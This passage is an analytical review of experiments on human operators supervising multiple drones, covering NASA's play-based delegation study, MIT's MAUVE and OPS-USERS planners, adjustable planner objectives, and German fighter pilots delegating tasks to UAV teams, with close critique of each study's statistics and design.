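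Under manual control, operators placed waypoints on the map and steered each camera by hand. Each of the plays took over part of this work:

| Play | What the software did | What the operator still did |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Sent one or more UAVs to circle a location, with their cameras already pointing at it | Spotted, marked and tracked vehicles |
| Route Recon | Planned flight paths around the road from wherever the UAVs were, and swept their cameras along it | Spotted, marked and tracked vehicles |
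| Prosecute Target | Locked the cameras of the assigned UAVs on the chosen target, and put a laser and a missile on standby | Chose the target, switched on the laser and fired |

There were also three sensor aids:

- A line-of-sight display drew a line from each camera to the spot it was looking at. Its "castling" function showed which other UAVs would get a good view of that spot if the operator turned their cameras towards it.
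- "Maintain" adjusted the zoom as the aircraft moved, so that the picture always covered the same area of ground.
- "Coupling" linked two or more cameras to one point, so that steering one of them steered the others.

An operator who couples two cameras still decides where both should look and delegates no part of the mission, so the sensor aids are not a delegation level between manual control and plays. The relevant comparison for delegation level is between plays and manual control, though the sensor aids help explain its results.

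### Results by task

| Measure | Manual | Sensor aids | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets attacked | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Composite score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |

On the most important task, plays made operators faster but not reliably more accurate. The gap between 56% and 60% was not significant. If missions averaged three high-value targets, it amounts to about three vehicles across the experiment. (The discussion in the NASA report gives 56% as the figure for plays, but the results give it as the manual figure.) In the city, attacks with plays took about half as long as manual ones, while on the road the three modes did not differ significantly.

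Fern and colleagues attributed the slow manual attacks in the city to the difficulty of aiming the second camera. The operator had to find the same Humvee again from another aircraft, among tall buildings and similar vehicles. Both the plays and the sensor aids could pass on where the first camera was looking. The attack times support this explanation, because attacks with the sensor aids were as fast as attacks with "Prosecute Target", even though only the play put the laser and the missile on standby automatically. Most of the time saved therefore probably came from help with aiming the second camera, and little from the menu steps that the play removed.

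However, the attack durations cover only attacks that took place, and operators with sensor aids attacked just 32% of their targets. Their time of 32 seconds may therefore reflect mainly the easy cases. This is less of a problem for plays, because operators attacked about as many targets with them as under manual control.

The control mode made no significant difference to tracking, and operators successfully tracked 59% of the Humvees on average. Plays did help with marking, as operators marked 66% of the civilian vehicles with plays and 58% under manual control. None of the three plays marked vehicles itself, so the improvement probably came from "Surveillance" and "Route Recon" keeping cameras pointed at the places where vehicles appeared.

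Operators under manual control answered more chat messages, but operators with plays answered faster. Manual operators answered only about 0.6 more messages per mission, and they didn't give more correct answers. The difference in speed may be partly due to which messages were answered, because an operator who replies either at once or not at all will have a short average response time. For example, if manual operators answered 55% of the messages as quickly as operators with plays did, and another 10% late, late answers of about 56 seconds each would account for the whole difference in speed.

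Rated workload didn't differ between the modes. NASA-TLX ratings were near the middle of the scale in all of them, with a standard error of about 2 points, so a ten-point difference would probably have been detectable, but a three-point one might not. The 2009 experiment had found lower ratings with plays.

Plays may have saved effort even though the workload ratings were equal. Operators who save time on camera work can rest or mark more cars, and the marking scores suggest that these operators marked more cars. A shared display also improved performance without significantly changing NASA-TLX workload ratings in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), in which eight pairs steered a simulated drone and a ground robot through a nuclear power plant. Partners sitting together finished in 293 seconds instead of 385 when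 the display let them see both robots' cameras. Their heart rate and skin conductance did not change significantly either, so the unchanged ratings were probably accurate.

### The composite score

To combine the four tasks, Fern and colleagues gave points for each event and expressed the total as a share of the maximum. The scoring table stayed visible at each operator's station. For a mission with three high-value targets and seven vehicles to track, the points are:

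| Event | Number | Points if correct | Points lost | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value target | 3 | 50 | 100 for attacking any other vehicle | 150 |
| Vehicle to track | 7 | 20 | 10 if missed | 140 |
| Civilian vehicle | 30 | 5 | 2 if missed | 150 |
| Chat message | 6 | 10 | 5 if missed | 60 |
| Total | | | | 500 |

Marking a civilian vehicle is worth 7 points in practice, since it earns 5 and avoids a loss of 2. The advantage of plays over manual control in marking was 7.9 percentage points before rounding, which adds

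$$30 \times (0.662 - 0.583) \times 7 \approx 17 \text{ points.}$$

Speed adds nothing. An attack after 33 seconds earns the same 50 points as one after 65, so the largest difference between plays and manual control has no direct effect on the score. The small difference in attack accuracy adds about 6 points if it is taken at face value:

$$3 \times (0.604 - 0.562) \times 50 \approx 6 \text{ points.}$$

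That adds up to 23 points out of 500, or 4.6%. The actual scores were 66.2% with plays and 61.6% under manual control, also a gap of 4.6 percentage points. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out tracking, chat and attacks on the wrong vehicle, and the number of targets varied. But the calculation indicates that most of the lead came from marking civilian cars, the third of the four priorities.

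That lead was not statistically significant. Plays did have the highest composite score, as the abstract of the NASA report stresses, but the test in the results section shows a significant difference only between the sensor aids and the other two modes. The study therefore doesn't show that plays beat manual control on overall mission success as the experimenters defined it. Fern and colleagues correctly point out that a score which counted speed would have favoured plays more, and a commander might well care more about 30 seconds in an attack than about two more marked cars. But how much weight to give speed is a decision about the mission, and it has to be made before anyone sees the results.

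The low score for the sensor aids is harder to explain. It was 14 percentage points below manual control, or about 70 points in the example mission. Missed high-value targets explain about 36 of those points, and unanswered messages could explain at most 9 more. Operators with sensor aids did very slightly better at marking, so about 28 points remain unexplained. A wrong attack loses 100 points, so one in every three or four missions would account for the rest, but so would somewhat worse tracking. Like the 2009 charts, the NASA report includes no count of wrong attacks for any mode, which is a serious gap in a study of armed aircraft.

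### Task fit

Fern and colleagues attribute the results for plays mainly to how well the plays fitted the mission. The operators had to watch an entrance, watch a road and attack vehicles, and they had one play for each task, so it was obvious when to use each one. The plays also controlled the flight path and the camera together, so a single command produced a useful picture.

This explanation is plausible and agrees with the marking results, but the experiment couldn't test it because all the missions were of the same kind and every play suited them. Showing that fit was the cause would have required missions that the plays fitted badly, such as a search for a vehicle that leaves the road, and a finding that the advantage disappeared in those missions. The report calls the value of task-specific plays "confirmed", but the experiment confirmed only that well-fitting plays improved marking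 and that they shortened attacks in the city.

### Unfamiliar sensor aids

The explanation for the sensor aids is lack of practice. The name "castling" doesn't make it obvious what the function is good for during an attack, and operators had only a briefing and two practice missions with the aids before the measured missions. Fern and colleagues suggest that the operators spent attention on working out how to use the aids.

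Experienced operators are the natural comparison because the aids were developed through work with them. Oron-Gilad, Porat and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Support Tools and Layouts for MOMU (Multiple Operator Multiple UAV) Environments*, tested proficient operators with a similar aid for keeping a steady picture. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report a series of studies with Israeli military operators who had years of experience. In one study, ten operators followed a vehicle through a city with either one UAV or two coupled ones. They kept it locked in view 42% of the time with the coupled pair and 31% with the single aircraft. In another, a single operator watching a building with two UAVs took six minutes to settle into the mission without aids and two minutes with a toolkit that included coupling.

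The aids can therefore work for experienced operators. But even these operators missed about as many vehicles with the toolkit as without it, so practice alone probably would not have given the sensor aids an advantage in NASA's missions.

Lack of practice also doesn't fully explain why the gamers did worse with the aids than without them. Every manual function was still there, and an operator who ignored the aids should have attacked about 56% of the targets, not 32%. The average composite score with the aids, 47.5%, was even below the 50% that participants had to reach in their earlier practice missions to continue. Using the aids must have hurt their performance. Coupling itself may be one reason, since pointing two cameras at the same Humvee takes both off the entrance and leaves a pair with three UAVs only one other camera.

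The participants' opinions do little to settle this. They rated the aids and the plays equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, and about equally easy to use. According to the discussion section, however, they found castling and "Maintain" of little use, and many thought the aids made their attacks worse. The average may hide large differences between the aids, although 6.75 leaves little room for a low rating.

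### Narrowed attention

The third explanation concerns the chat messages. Fern and colleagues suspect that plays and sensor aids caused tunnelling, where operators concentrated on the camera pictures and overlooked the rest of the screen. The chat window was in the lower left corner, next to the map. An operator placing waypoints by hand has to keep looking at the map and will notice a new message beside it, but an operator with a play running has less reason to look there.

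The same discussion treats the higher marking accuracy and the faster chat answers as signs that plays left operators with spare attention. Both can be true, if operators had more attention to spare and spent it on the pictures. But neither measure is conclusive. Better-aimed cameras alone could explain the higher marking accuracy. Chat is the better secondary task because it doesn't depend on the cameras, but the chat results are mixed. Using an eye tracker, or moving the chat window to the other side of the screen for half the missions, would have separated the effect of the window's position from that of the operator's spare attention.

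*Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar hint from an experiment with ground robots. Two-person teams controlled 24 robots, either by placing waypoints or with automated path planning. The automation improved performance, but measures of how the teams worked suggested that it might weaken their awareness of the situation. If plays have the same effect, UAV operators would be less aware of things the camera pictures don't show, such as fuel, airspace and messages from troops.

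### Twelve gamers in six pairs

All twelve participants were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week. None had flown an aircraft or operated a UAV. Fern and colleagues chose gamers because gaming experience is known to improve performance on this kind of task. Choosing gamers may have reduced the advantage of plays, since someone good with a controller has less to gain when software steers the camera. The evidence on gaming is mixed, however. Kenan and colleagues found that operators with more gaming and spatial skill had fewer collisions but did not finish significantly sooner.

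The small number of pairs is a bigger problem than who was in them. Each pair flew four missions in each mode, so the twelve operators produced 144 results for most measures. The statistical analysis treated the operators as independent, but they weren't. When one partner borrowed a UAV, the other had one fewer, and partners who communicated well probably both did better. Kenan and colleagues used the pair as the unit for their performance measures, which is safer.

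If the six pairs are the unit of analysis, the evidence for some results is weak. The usual test compares the differences between the modes with the ordinary variation, and the ratio, $F$, has to exceed a threshold. For the marking results, $F$ was 4.00 and the threshold was about 3.1, but with six pairs the threshold would be 4.1. $F$ would also change, up or down, so it's impossible to tell whether the marking advantage would still be significant. The results for attack time ($F = 13.5$) and for the composite score of the sensor aids ($F = 14.1$) are much further above the threshold.

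A study of six pairs can also miss real differences. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two modes only if that difference is about 1.4 times as large as its standard deviation across pairs. The shared display that Kenan and colleagues tested had effects of that size on performance. A lead of 4.6 points in a score that varies a lot between missions could easily be real and go undetected. So the composite scores show neither that plays are better than manual control nor that the two are equal.

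Running many tests raises the chance of false positives. Each of about eleven measures was tested for effects of control mode, number of UAVs, area and all their combinations, giving about 77 effects. If none were real, about four would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The finding that operators answered chat messages faster with plays ($p = 0.033$) therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

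### What changes when two people share the aircraft

When a pair shares three UAVs, one operator starts with two and the other with one. The operator with one can watch and mark vehicles but can't attack, because an attack takes two aircraft. To get a second, that operator presses a request button and the partner has to approve. Operators were told to hand over a UAV when their partner needed it for a more important task.

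The software chose aircraft for a play only from those the operator already controlled, so "Prosecute Target" could not use one of the partner's UAVs. However large the task an operator delegates to software, the operator must still negotiate with the other person manually. That probably makes the differences between control modes smaller than they would be for one operator alone.

Having more aircraft helped at least as much as having plays. The composite score was 62% with five UAVs and 55% with three, a larger gap than the one between plays and manual control, and this one was significant. The gain came from lower-priority work. In the city, operators marked 60% of civilian vehicles with five UAVs and 47% with three. On the road, they marked 70% with five and 62% with three. Tracking and attacks didn't improve, which Fern and colleagues took to mean that pairs used their aircraft for the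 most important tasks first. The advantage of plays did not grow significantly with the number of UAVs, although one of the main reasons for having plays is to make a larger fleet easier to manage.

The NASA report concludes that partners moved aircraft between them as priorities changed. It gives no count of the handovers, and there was no condition in which one operator flew alone or each partner kept a fixed set of UAVs. Whether sharing helped is therefore unknown, and experiments that did make such comparisons found modest effects:

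- In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014), 24 pairs searched for disaster victims with 24 simulated robots. Pairs who shared all the robots found about as many victims as pairs who divided them, but rated their workload lower and talked more than three times as much.
- Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023), in *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, let 26 pairs work with and without the ability to send each other robots. Sharing cut the distance that the robots travelled by about 7% but didn't raise the score, and some operators lost time waiting for robots to arrive.
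- Porat and colleagues compared teams with single operators who had the same number of UAVs. Three experienced operators with three aircraft missed 1% of the vehicles entering and leaving a building, while one operator with the toolkit missed 3%. The team also reported the same vehicle twice much more often, in 25% of cases against 8%.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, workload was lower mainly for the busier partner in each pair, which suggests that partners helped each other. If that happened in MUSIM too, an operator who saved effort by using a play may have put that effort into the other person's vehicles, and the saving would not show up in the individual ratings. NASA's pairs were friends or co-workers, so they may have been more ready to help each other than strangers. Only four of the 24 pairs in the robot experiment knew each other beforehand, and those four tended to talk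 more.

The short missions are a further difficulty. The two-person teams that Porat and colleagues observed needed about ten minutes to settle into a mission, compared with six for a single operator with the same two aircraft. NASA's missions lasted eight minutes. Its pairs had separate areas to watch and had practised together, so they may have settled faster, but they probably still spent part of each mission sorting out who needed which aircraft. In a mission of several hours, that time would matter much less, and the effect of the control mode could be quite different.

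## Operators working with automated planners at MIT

In two simulators from Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT, software kept a plan for the whole mission and the operator had to judge it, whereas an operator who calls a play knows roughly what the aircraft will do. In the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE), four armed UAVs took off with a complete plan, which the operator repaired as circumstances changed. In OPS-USERS, the operator stated goals and a planner kept proposing new ways to meet them.

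### Four UAVs and an attack schedule

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people supervised a simulated attack on enemy air defences in MAUVE. Nine were in the US military or in officer training. Each mission had 19 targets and lasted 30 minutes, at about four times the speed of a real attack. The UAVs flew their routes automatically, but each had to arm and fire within a short time window at every target.

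The operator also had to handle unexpected changes, such as a new target, a new threat area or a UAV that had to return to base. Each operator flew one mission with seven changes and one with 13. In the busier mission, two or three changes sometimes came within a minute.

The experimenters varied the help that operators got with the schedule, at four levels with three people each:

| Level (and its name in the study) | What the software provided | Who armed and fired |
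|---|---|---|
| Table ("manual") | Arrival times and deadlines as text | The operator |
| Timeline ("passive") | The same information as coloured bars covering the next 15 minutes | The operator |
| Advice ("active") | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and a suggestion of which deadline to postpone | The operator |
| Veto ("super active") | The timeline, with up to 30 seconds' warning before each arming or firing | The software, unless the operator stopped it |

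None of these levels let the operator delegate a larger part of the mission in one command. The veto level removed two routine commands per target, or 38 in a mission where every attack went ahead, but it mainly gave the software more authority. The software fired by default, whereas in the 2009 Army experiment the operator always decided whether to fire.

Cummings and Mitchell explain in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a journal article on the same experiment, that they deliberately kept the automation of flying and navigation constant. The fairest test of authority is therefore to compare the veto level with the timeline level, since the veto level used the timeline but left out the advice. Comparing the table level with the timeline level tests only the display.

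### Acting unless vetoed

Operators with the veto level had the best scores overall, on a scale that rewarded correct strikes and deducted points for mistakes. In the mission with 13 changes, they scored significantly higher than operators with advice ($p = 0.032$), but not significantly higher than those with the timeline or the table. In the mission with seven changes, scores didn't differ between levels.

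Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long at least one UAV was waiting for attention it needed. This time was shortest with the veto level, but the difference from the timeline was not statistically significant ($p = 0.078$). This comparison best isolates the effect of authority, so the study offers only weak evidence that letting the automation act by default helps. With three people per level, one unusually good operator could have produced the difference.

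Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that a UAV needed them. Mitchell and colleagues attributed 63% of the waiting to this cause in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. Only 5% and 11%, respectively, occurred because the operator was busy with another UAV. They concluded that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous the vehicles are.

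That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages depend on how the researchers classified the waits. They attributed a wait to lost awareness whenever the operator was neither working on that UAV nor moving promptly to it from another. These waits also correlated strongly with low scores ($r = -0.89$), but the correlation is partly built in, because a missed target both lowered the score and added a fixed 30 seconds of waiting.

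The veto level didn't clearly reduce workload. NASA-TLX ratings were much the same at all four levels. As a secondary task, operators answered questions from commanders in a chat window. Those with the timeline or advice replied faster than those with the table. Operators with the veto level had the least to do, but they were no faster than those with the table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators spent the time keeping track of what the software was doing.

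The most serious errors were strikes on targets that headquarters had just removed from the orders. The summary of the MIT report calls these targets "friendly" and says the veto level led to more such strikes. Operators with the veto level made more of them than operators with the timeline or advice, but operators with the table, who fired every weapon themselves, made the most. The differences were far from significant ($p = 0.878$). There were only eight wrong strikes in the whole experiment, seven of them in the busier mission, and those seven could have been split among the four conditions as evenly as three, two, one and one.

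Another count in the report suggests that the three operators with the veto level made at most about two wrong strikes. They nominally had five chances each to make this error, or 15 in all, and they correctly cancelled the attack 13 times. In eight of those 13 cases, they removed the target from the UAV's route instead of using the veto button, although this took more steps.

Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias in the errors, meaning that operators accepted the software's action without looking for reasons against it. This bias can't be the whole explanation, since the operators with the least automation did worst. Late orders in a busy mission may have been enough to cause mistakes at any level. But at the veto level, an operator who overlooks a message from headquarters can make the mistake by doing nothing, while at the other three levels the operator has to press a button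 to make it.

### Advice that made things worse

In the busier mission, operators scored lowest when the software advised them, although researchers had expected the two to work well together. The software highlighted periods when several UAVs would need the operator at once and suggested asking headquarters to postpone a deadline. Following the suggestion removed that clash but sometimes created another later.

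Headquarters could also refuse. If the operator sent a request $t$ seconds before the deadline, the probability of approval was

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/450}$$

The formula gives a request an 86% chance of success at 15 minutes, 49% at five minutes and 12% at one minute. Operators didn't know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests were more likely to succeed.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the highlighting led operators to try to perfect the schedule of all four UAVs for the next 15 minutes, when they should have been handling the next few. They kept requesting postponements and lost track of the map, and some flew UAVs through threat areas. Operators with only the table couldn't easily see clashes later in the schedule, so they didn't try to fix them, and they scored better than expected.

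The researchers also think that operators overestimated small probabilities, because many went on asking until the last moment. But persistence was not such a bad bet. A reply took five seconds, so an operator could ask 12 times in the final minute. If each request was a separate draw, the chance that at least one succeeded was

$$1 - e^{-(60+55+\dots+5)/450} \approx 58\%.$$

The operator would probably save the target, but the other three UAVs would get no attention for a minute. That tradeoff is hard to judge under pressure, and the advice encouraged operators to make it repeatedly.

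Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had reached a different result in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Their operators controlled up to four UAVs under three conditions: manual control, software that needed approval before it acted, and software that acted unless vetoed. Approval before action gave the best performance and situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell treat their own advice level as the nearest equivalent, but the match isn't close. MAUVE suggested schedule changes, which the operator then had to request from someone else, and never offered to carry out an attack once the operator approved. The two experiments' results on approval therefore conflict less than they seem to. The 2002 result is also not settled, because a later study by Ruff's group found no difference between approval and veto.

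The busier mission overwhelmed some operators, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how two of them coped. One gave up on a UAV, left it circling for more than seven minutes and lost its last three targets, but kept two of the other aircraft on schedule. The other tried to keep all four going and missed six targets. These cases illustrate how repairing one UAV's plan can disrupt the rest of the mission, but two cases can't establish which strategy is better.

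### Goals for a decentralised planner

OPS-USERS automated that kind of repair. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe missions in which two unarmed UAVs, one armed UAV and an uncrewed boat had to work together to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

The planner was decentralised, which means that no single computer assigned the jobs. Each vehicle bid for tasks, its bid being the amount by which a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second. The operator's part was a repeating cycle:

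1. **Goal.** The operator marks an area to search, with a priority and a time window, or labels a newly found target as hostile, friendly or unknown. A hostile label creates tasks to track and destroy the target.
2. **Proposed plan.** Software at the control station looks for a better set of tasks. When it predicts an improvement of at least 10%, a button turns green and a sound alerts the operator.
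3. **Comparison.** A separate screen shows the current plan, the proposal and a working copy as three shapes. More colour in a shape means more area searched and more tasks done. The operator can drag an omitted task into the working copy, and the planner recalculates. If there is too little time or fuel, or a more important task is in the way, the task pops back out.
4. **Acceptance.** The operator accepts the proposal or the working copy, or keeps the current plan. The vehicles receive the list of tasks and settle among themselves which of them does what.

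The delegation level was high because the software chose the vehicle, the route and the timing, and the operator could not give an order to a particular vehicle. The authority level was mixed. The operator had to approve each new plan and each missile launch, but vehicles with time to spare could select their own search areas and swap tasks without approval.

The planner had a weakness that a person could make up for. It divided the map into cells, each with a probability $p$ of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observed a fraction $f$ of a cell, the planner updated the probability to

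$$p_{\text{new}} = p\,(1-f).$$

If a cell had a 40% probability of containing a target and the vehicle searched half of it, 20% remained. Since targets moved, the probability also spread between neighbouring cells. Each vehicle then chose the path most likely to reveal something new, but it planned only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grows exponentially with path length. It could therefore keep searching nearby cells while a promising corner of the map stayed unsearched. An operator could notice the corner and order a search there.

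### The 50% improvement

Cummings and colleagues report that human guidance increased the number of targets found by up to 50%, but this figure comes from an unusual comparison.

Thirty-one people each flew three ten-minute missions, with a prompt to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could have produced a plan every ten seconds, but the experimenters held the extra ones back. A statistical analysis then grouped the participants by how they had responded to the prompts. Only nine had followed the instruction to evaluate the plans when prompted. They changed about 30% of the plans and performed better than the other 22.

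The researchers then compared the nine with one operator who acted with perfect obedience in 27 missions, accepting every proposal at once and creating search tasks only when prompted.

| Measure | Nine active operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every prompt interval, and up to 50% better |
| Area searched | Up to 30% better with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
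| Time for which found targets stayed tracked | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No gain ($p = 0.974$) |

The result for targets found is convincing evidence that good operators can improve on this planner. It can't be used to estimate how much an average operator adds, because Cummings and colleagues left out the 22 weaker performers. Some of those 22 might have done no better than the obedient operator, or even worse. The comparison also combines two kinds of guidance, editing the plans and ordering extra searches, so the contribution of each is unknown. Ordering searches is probably more important, given the planner's short horizon, but testing that would require a third group who could do only one of the two.

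Extra guidance from operators did not improve the tracking or destruction of targets. Operators had no direct way to improve tracking, and the planner already kept targets in track 79–99% of the time. For an attack, the software followed fixed rules to keep the armed UAV near a hostile target, and then a person approved the missile, as the obedient operator also did. These results show that the planner managed well without extra guidance in short missions with few targets, but they don't show that people can't help with tracking.

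### How often to offer a new plan

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examines how the prompts affected different kinds of operators. Rapid replanning could cause a high workload and eventually worse performance, as it did for operators who ignored the prompts and imposed their own rapid replans. People who played video games tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better, while those with a negative attitude to UAVs did worse. Cooperation wasn't assigned at random, though, so the gamers may have performed better for other reasons.

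The nine active operators were less affected. They were busy for 44% of the mission on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance drops, and their workload didn't differ significantly between the three prompt intervals. They still found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds ($p = 0.046$), but there was no difference between 45 and 120 seconds.

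Workload isn't the only possible reason, because the obedient operator, who had nothing to think about, also searched less area when the prompts were frequent. Cummings and colleagues explain that vehicles search when they have no other task. With a longer interval, new tracking and attack tasks wait for the next replan, and the vehicles keep searching in the meantime. Some of the reduction in area searched under rapid replanning therefore came from the vehicles' behaviour and would remain even if the operator had unlimited attention.

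Performance also fell with more replanning in the MAUVE experiment, but there the mission itself changed seven or 13 times and the operator had to respond. In OPS-USERS the mission was similar at every interval, and only the number of offers changed. A designer can't stop new threats from appearing but can decide how often the software interrupts the operator with a slightly better plan.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of the participants were frustrated with the planner, and that one complained it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Clare's own experiment let operators change the planner's priorities.

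### Letting operators change the planner's objectives

A planner ranks plans with an objective function, a formula that scores each plan on several weighted quantities. In most systems, the designers fix the weights in advance. Clare let operators set them by selecting from five quantities: area covered, searches ordered by the operator, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed, and fuel saved. A selected quantity had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when unselected.

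Thirty people took part, ten using each of three versions. The first group had a fixed formula, the second could select one priority at a time, and the third could select any combination of priorities. Each person flew one 20-minute mission with constant orders and another with new orders every five minutes.

| Measure | Fixed formula | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, constant orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
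| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Questions answered correctly, constant orders | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Questions answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Time busy, constant orders | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Time busy, changing orders | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Own performance rating (out of 5), constant orders | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Own performance rating (out of 5), changing orders | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

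Adjustable priorities did not significantly improve any overall measure of mission performance. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues emphasise the benefits for situation awareness. Operators who could combine priorities answered more questions correctly, and both groups with adjustable priorities were better at relabelling unknown targets when intelligence arrived. They did not spend significantly more time on the planning screen, so the extra control did not measurably increase their work.

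The evidence for better awareness has two weaknesses. One is a flaw in the mission with changing orders, which forbade attacks for the first ten minutes. Operators with a fixed formula couldn't stop the planner from suggesting attacks, and could refuse them only by pressing a button that also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten pressed it at least once. This may be why they took 22 seconds to answer a question asked about four minutes into the mission, when the others took nine. The flaw probably doesn't explain all of the difference in awareness, because in the mission with constant orders, where the problem didn't arise, they still relabelled only 40% of unknown targets correctly, against about 64% in the other groups. The second weakness is the number of statistical tests. Clare ran about 36 and calculated that a result would need $p < 0.0014$ to be safe from false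 positives. The overall differences in question accuracy ($p = 0.046$) and relabelling ($p = 0.006$) don't meet that standard.

When the orders were simply to find new targets, operators using the version that had them select a single priority found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets in the first five minutes, compared with 5.8 and 5.9 in the other groups. But three of the ten operators in this group also destroyed a hostile target while attacks were forbidden, which nobody in the other groups did. If the version made no difference, all three violations would still fall in one group about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that selecting a single priority led to them.

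Clare and colleagues suspect that the violations came from having to change the settings so often. Operators limited to one priority at a time made 28 changes per mission, or one every 42 seconds, while those who could combine priorities made 12. A mission usually has several aims at once, so an operator who can set only one priority has to keep switching to get an acceptable plan.

Operators who could combine priorities were also the most satisfied with their own performance, although they didn't perform better. They were no more satisfied with the plans than the other groups were, and one wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Their higher confidence in their own performance would be useful if it stopped them from working against a good planner, but harmful if it made them check its plans less.

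### The price of judging every plan

An operator who states goals doesn't have to choose vehicles and routes, but must decide on each plan the planner proposes. If comparing plans takes $c$ seconds and a proposal arrives every $I$ seconds, comparisons take $c/I$ of the operator's time. Ten-second comparisons take a third of the mission when proposals arrive every 30 seconds, and 8% when they arrive every two minutes. This time depends on the number of proposals rather than the number of vehicles, so delegating at a higher level doesn't reduce it unless the planner also makes fewer proposals.

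Most of the comparisons don't lead the operator to change the plan. The active operators in OPS-USERS altered about three proposals in ten, so in a ten-minute mission with 20 prompts they would have studied about 14 plans that they left unchanged, without knowing in advance which ones. The obedient operator avoided this work by accepting each plan in about half a second, but found fewer targets.

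Automated planning can also make plans harder for the operator to understand. Software can display two plans so that the operator sees at a glance which one scores better on the planner's formula. But to spot a plan that scores well and still fails to serve the mission's purpose, the operator has to know what the formula leaves out. The participants in Clare's experiment had about 45 minutes of training, and several thought the planner was making poor decisions but could not tell why.

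If the software acts unless vetoed, as in MAUVE, the operator no longer has to give routine approvals but must still judge the software's decisions, and must notice any mistake before the time to veto runs out. Offering plans less often is a safer way to reduce the operator's workload. In OPS-USERS, active operators did as well with a prompt every two minutes as with one every 45 seconds, and the longer interval would reduce the number of comparisons in a ten-minute mission from about 13 to five. The best interval will depend on how quickly the situation changes and what else the operator has to do. A fighter pilot who delegates to other aircraft from the cockpit has much less attention to spare for comparing plans.

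## Fighter pilots delegating to one aircraft or to a team

An enemy can jam the radio link between a UAV and a distant control station, which is one reason to put the supervisor in a jet that flies with the UAVs. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) reports a test of this arrangement in a simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. Eight German Air Force pilots took part, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado (one of them a weapon systems officer), each with between 480 and 3,500 flying hours.

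Each pilot directed three armed UAVs from the cockpit and could delegate a task to one aircraft or to the group. Group tasks took an average of 9.5 seconds less to delegate. But the pilots chose when to delegate to the group, so the study is not a controlled comparison of delegation levels.

### From a team task to vehicle tasks

A vehicle task is a job for a single UAV, with all the details the aircraft's software needs to carry it out. A team task is a job that requires several aircraft to work together. For a team task, planning software on the pilot's jet works out which vehicle tasks are needed, assigns them to aircraft with suitable sensors and weapons, and schedules them to keep the mission short and use few resources.

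In the experiment, the team had to reconnoitre important targets, attack them and then check the damage. Suppose the target is a missile launcher. With vehicle tasks, the pilot's work would look like this:

1. Touch the launcher on the map, choose reconnaissance from a ring-shaped menu, check the settings, and give the task to the first UAV.
2. Touch the launcher again, choose an attack, check the settings, and give the task to the second UAV, to follow the reconnaissance.
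3. Do the same for the damage check, with the third UAV, to follow the attack.

With a team task, the pilot touches the launcher once, chooses the attack as a job for the team, checks the settings and hands it over. The planner creates the three vehicle tasks, which appear on the timeline. If the pilot dislikes an assignment, he can select that task and give it to another aircraft.

Pilots could also decide how much of the scheduling to leave to the planner:

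| What the pilot hands over | What the planner works out |
|---|---|
| A team task | The vehicle tasks, the aircraft, the order and the timing |
| A vehicle task for any aircraft | The aircraft, and the best place in its list of tasks |
| A vehicle task for a named aircraft | The best place in that aircraft's list |
| A vehicle task at a chosen place in an aircraft's list | The exact timing |
| A vehicle task with a fixed start time | Only the changes to other tasks |

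Heilemann and colleagues call the first two rows "team" delegation, but the pilot hands over a larger job only in the first. In the second, the pilot defines a single task without specifying which aircraft will do it.

Any new task can disturb the rest of the plan. Suppose the first UAV is due to reconnoitre the launcher from minute 10 to minute 12, and the second is due to attack it at minute 12. An anti-aircraft missile site appears, and the pilot sends the first UAV to deal with it, which takes five minutes. The reconnaissance moves to minute 15, so the attack has to move to minute 17. The planner makes both changes, but a pilot planning by hand has to notice that the second UAV's task depends on the first's, or the attack will begin before the reconnaissance is done.

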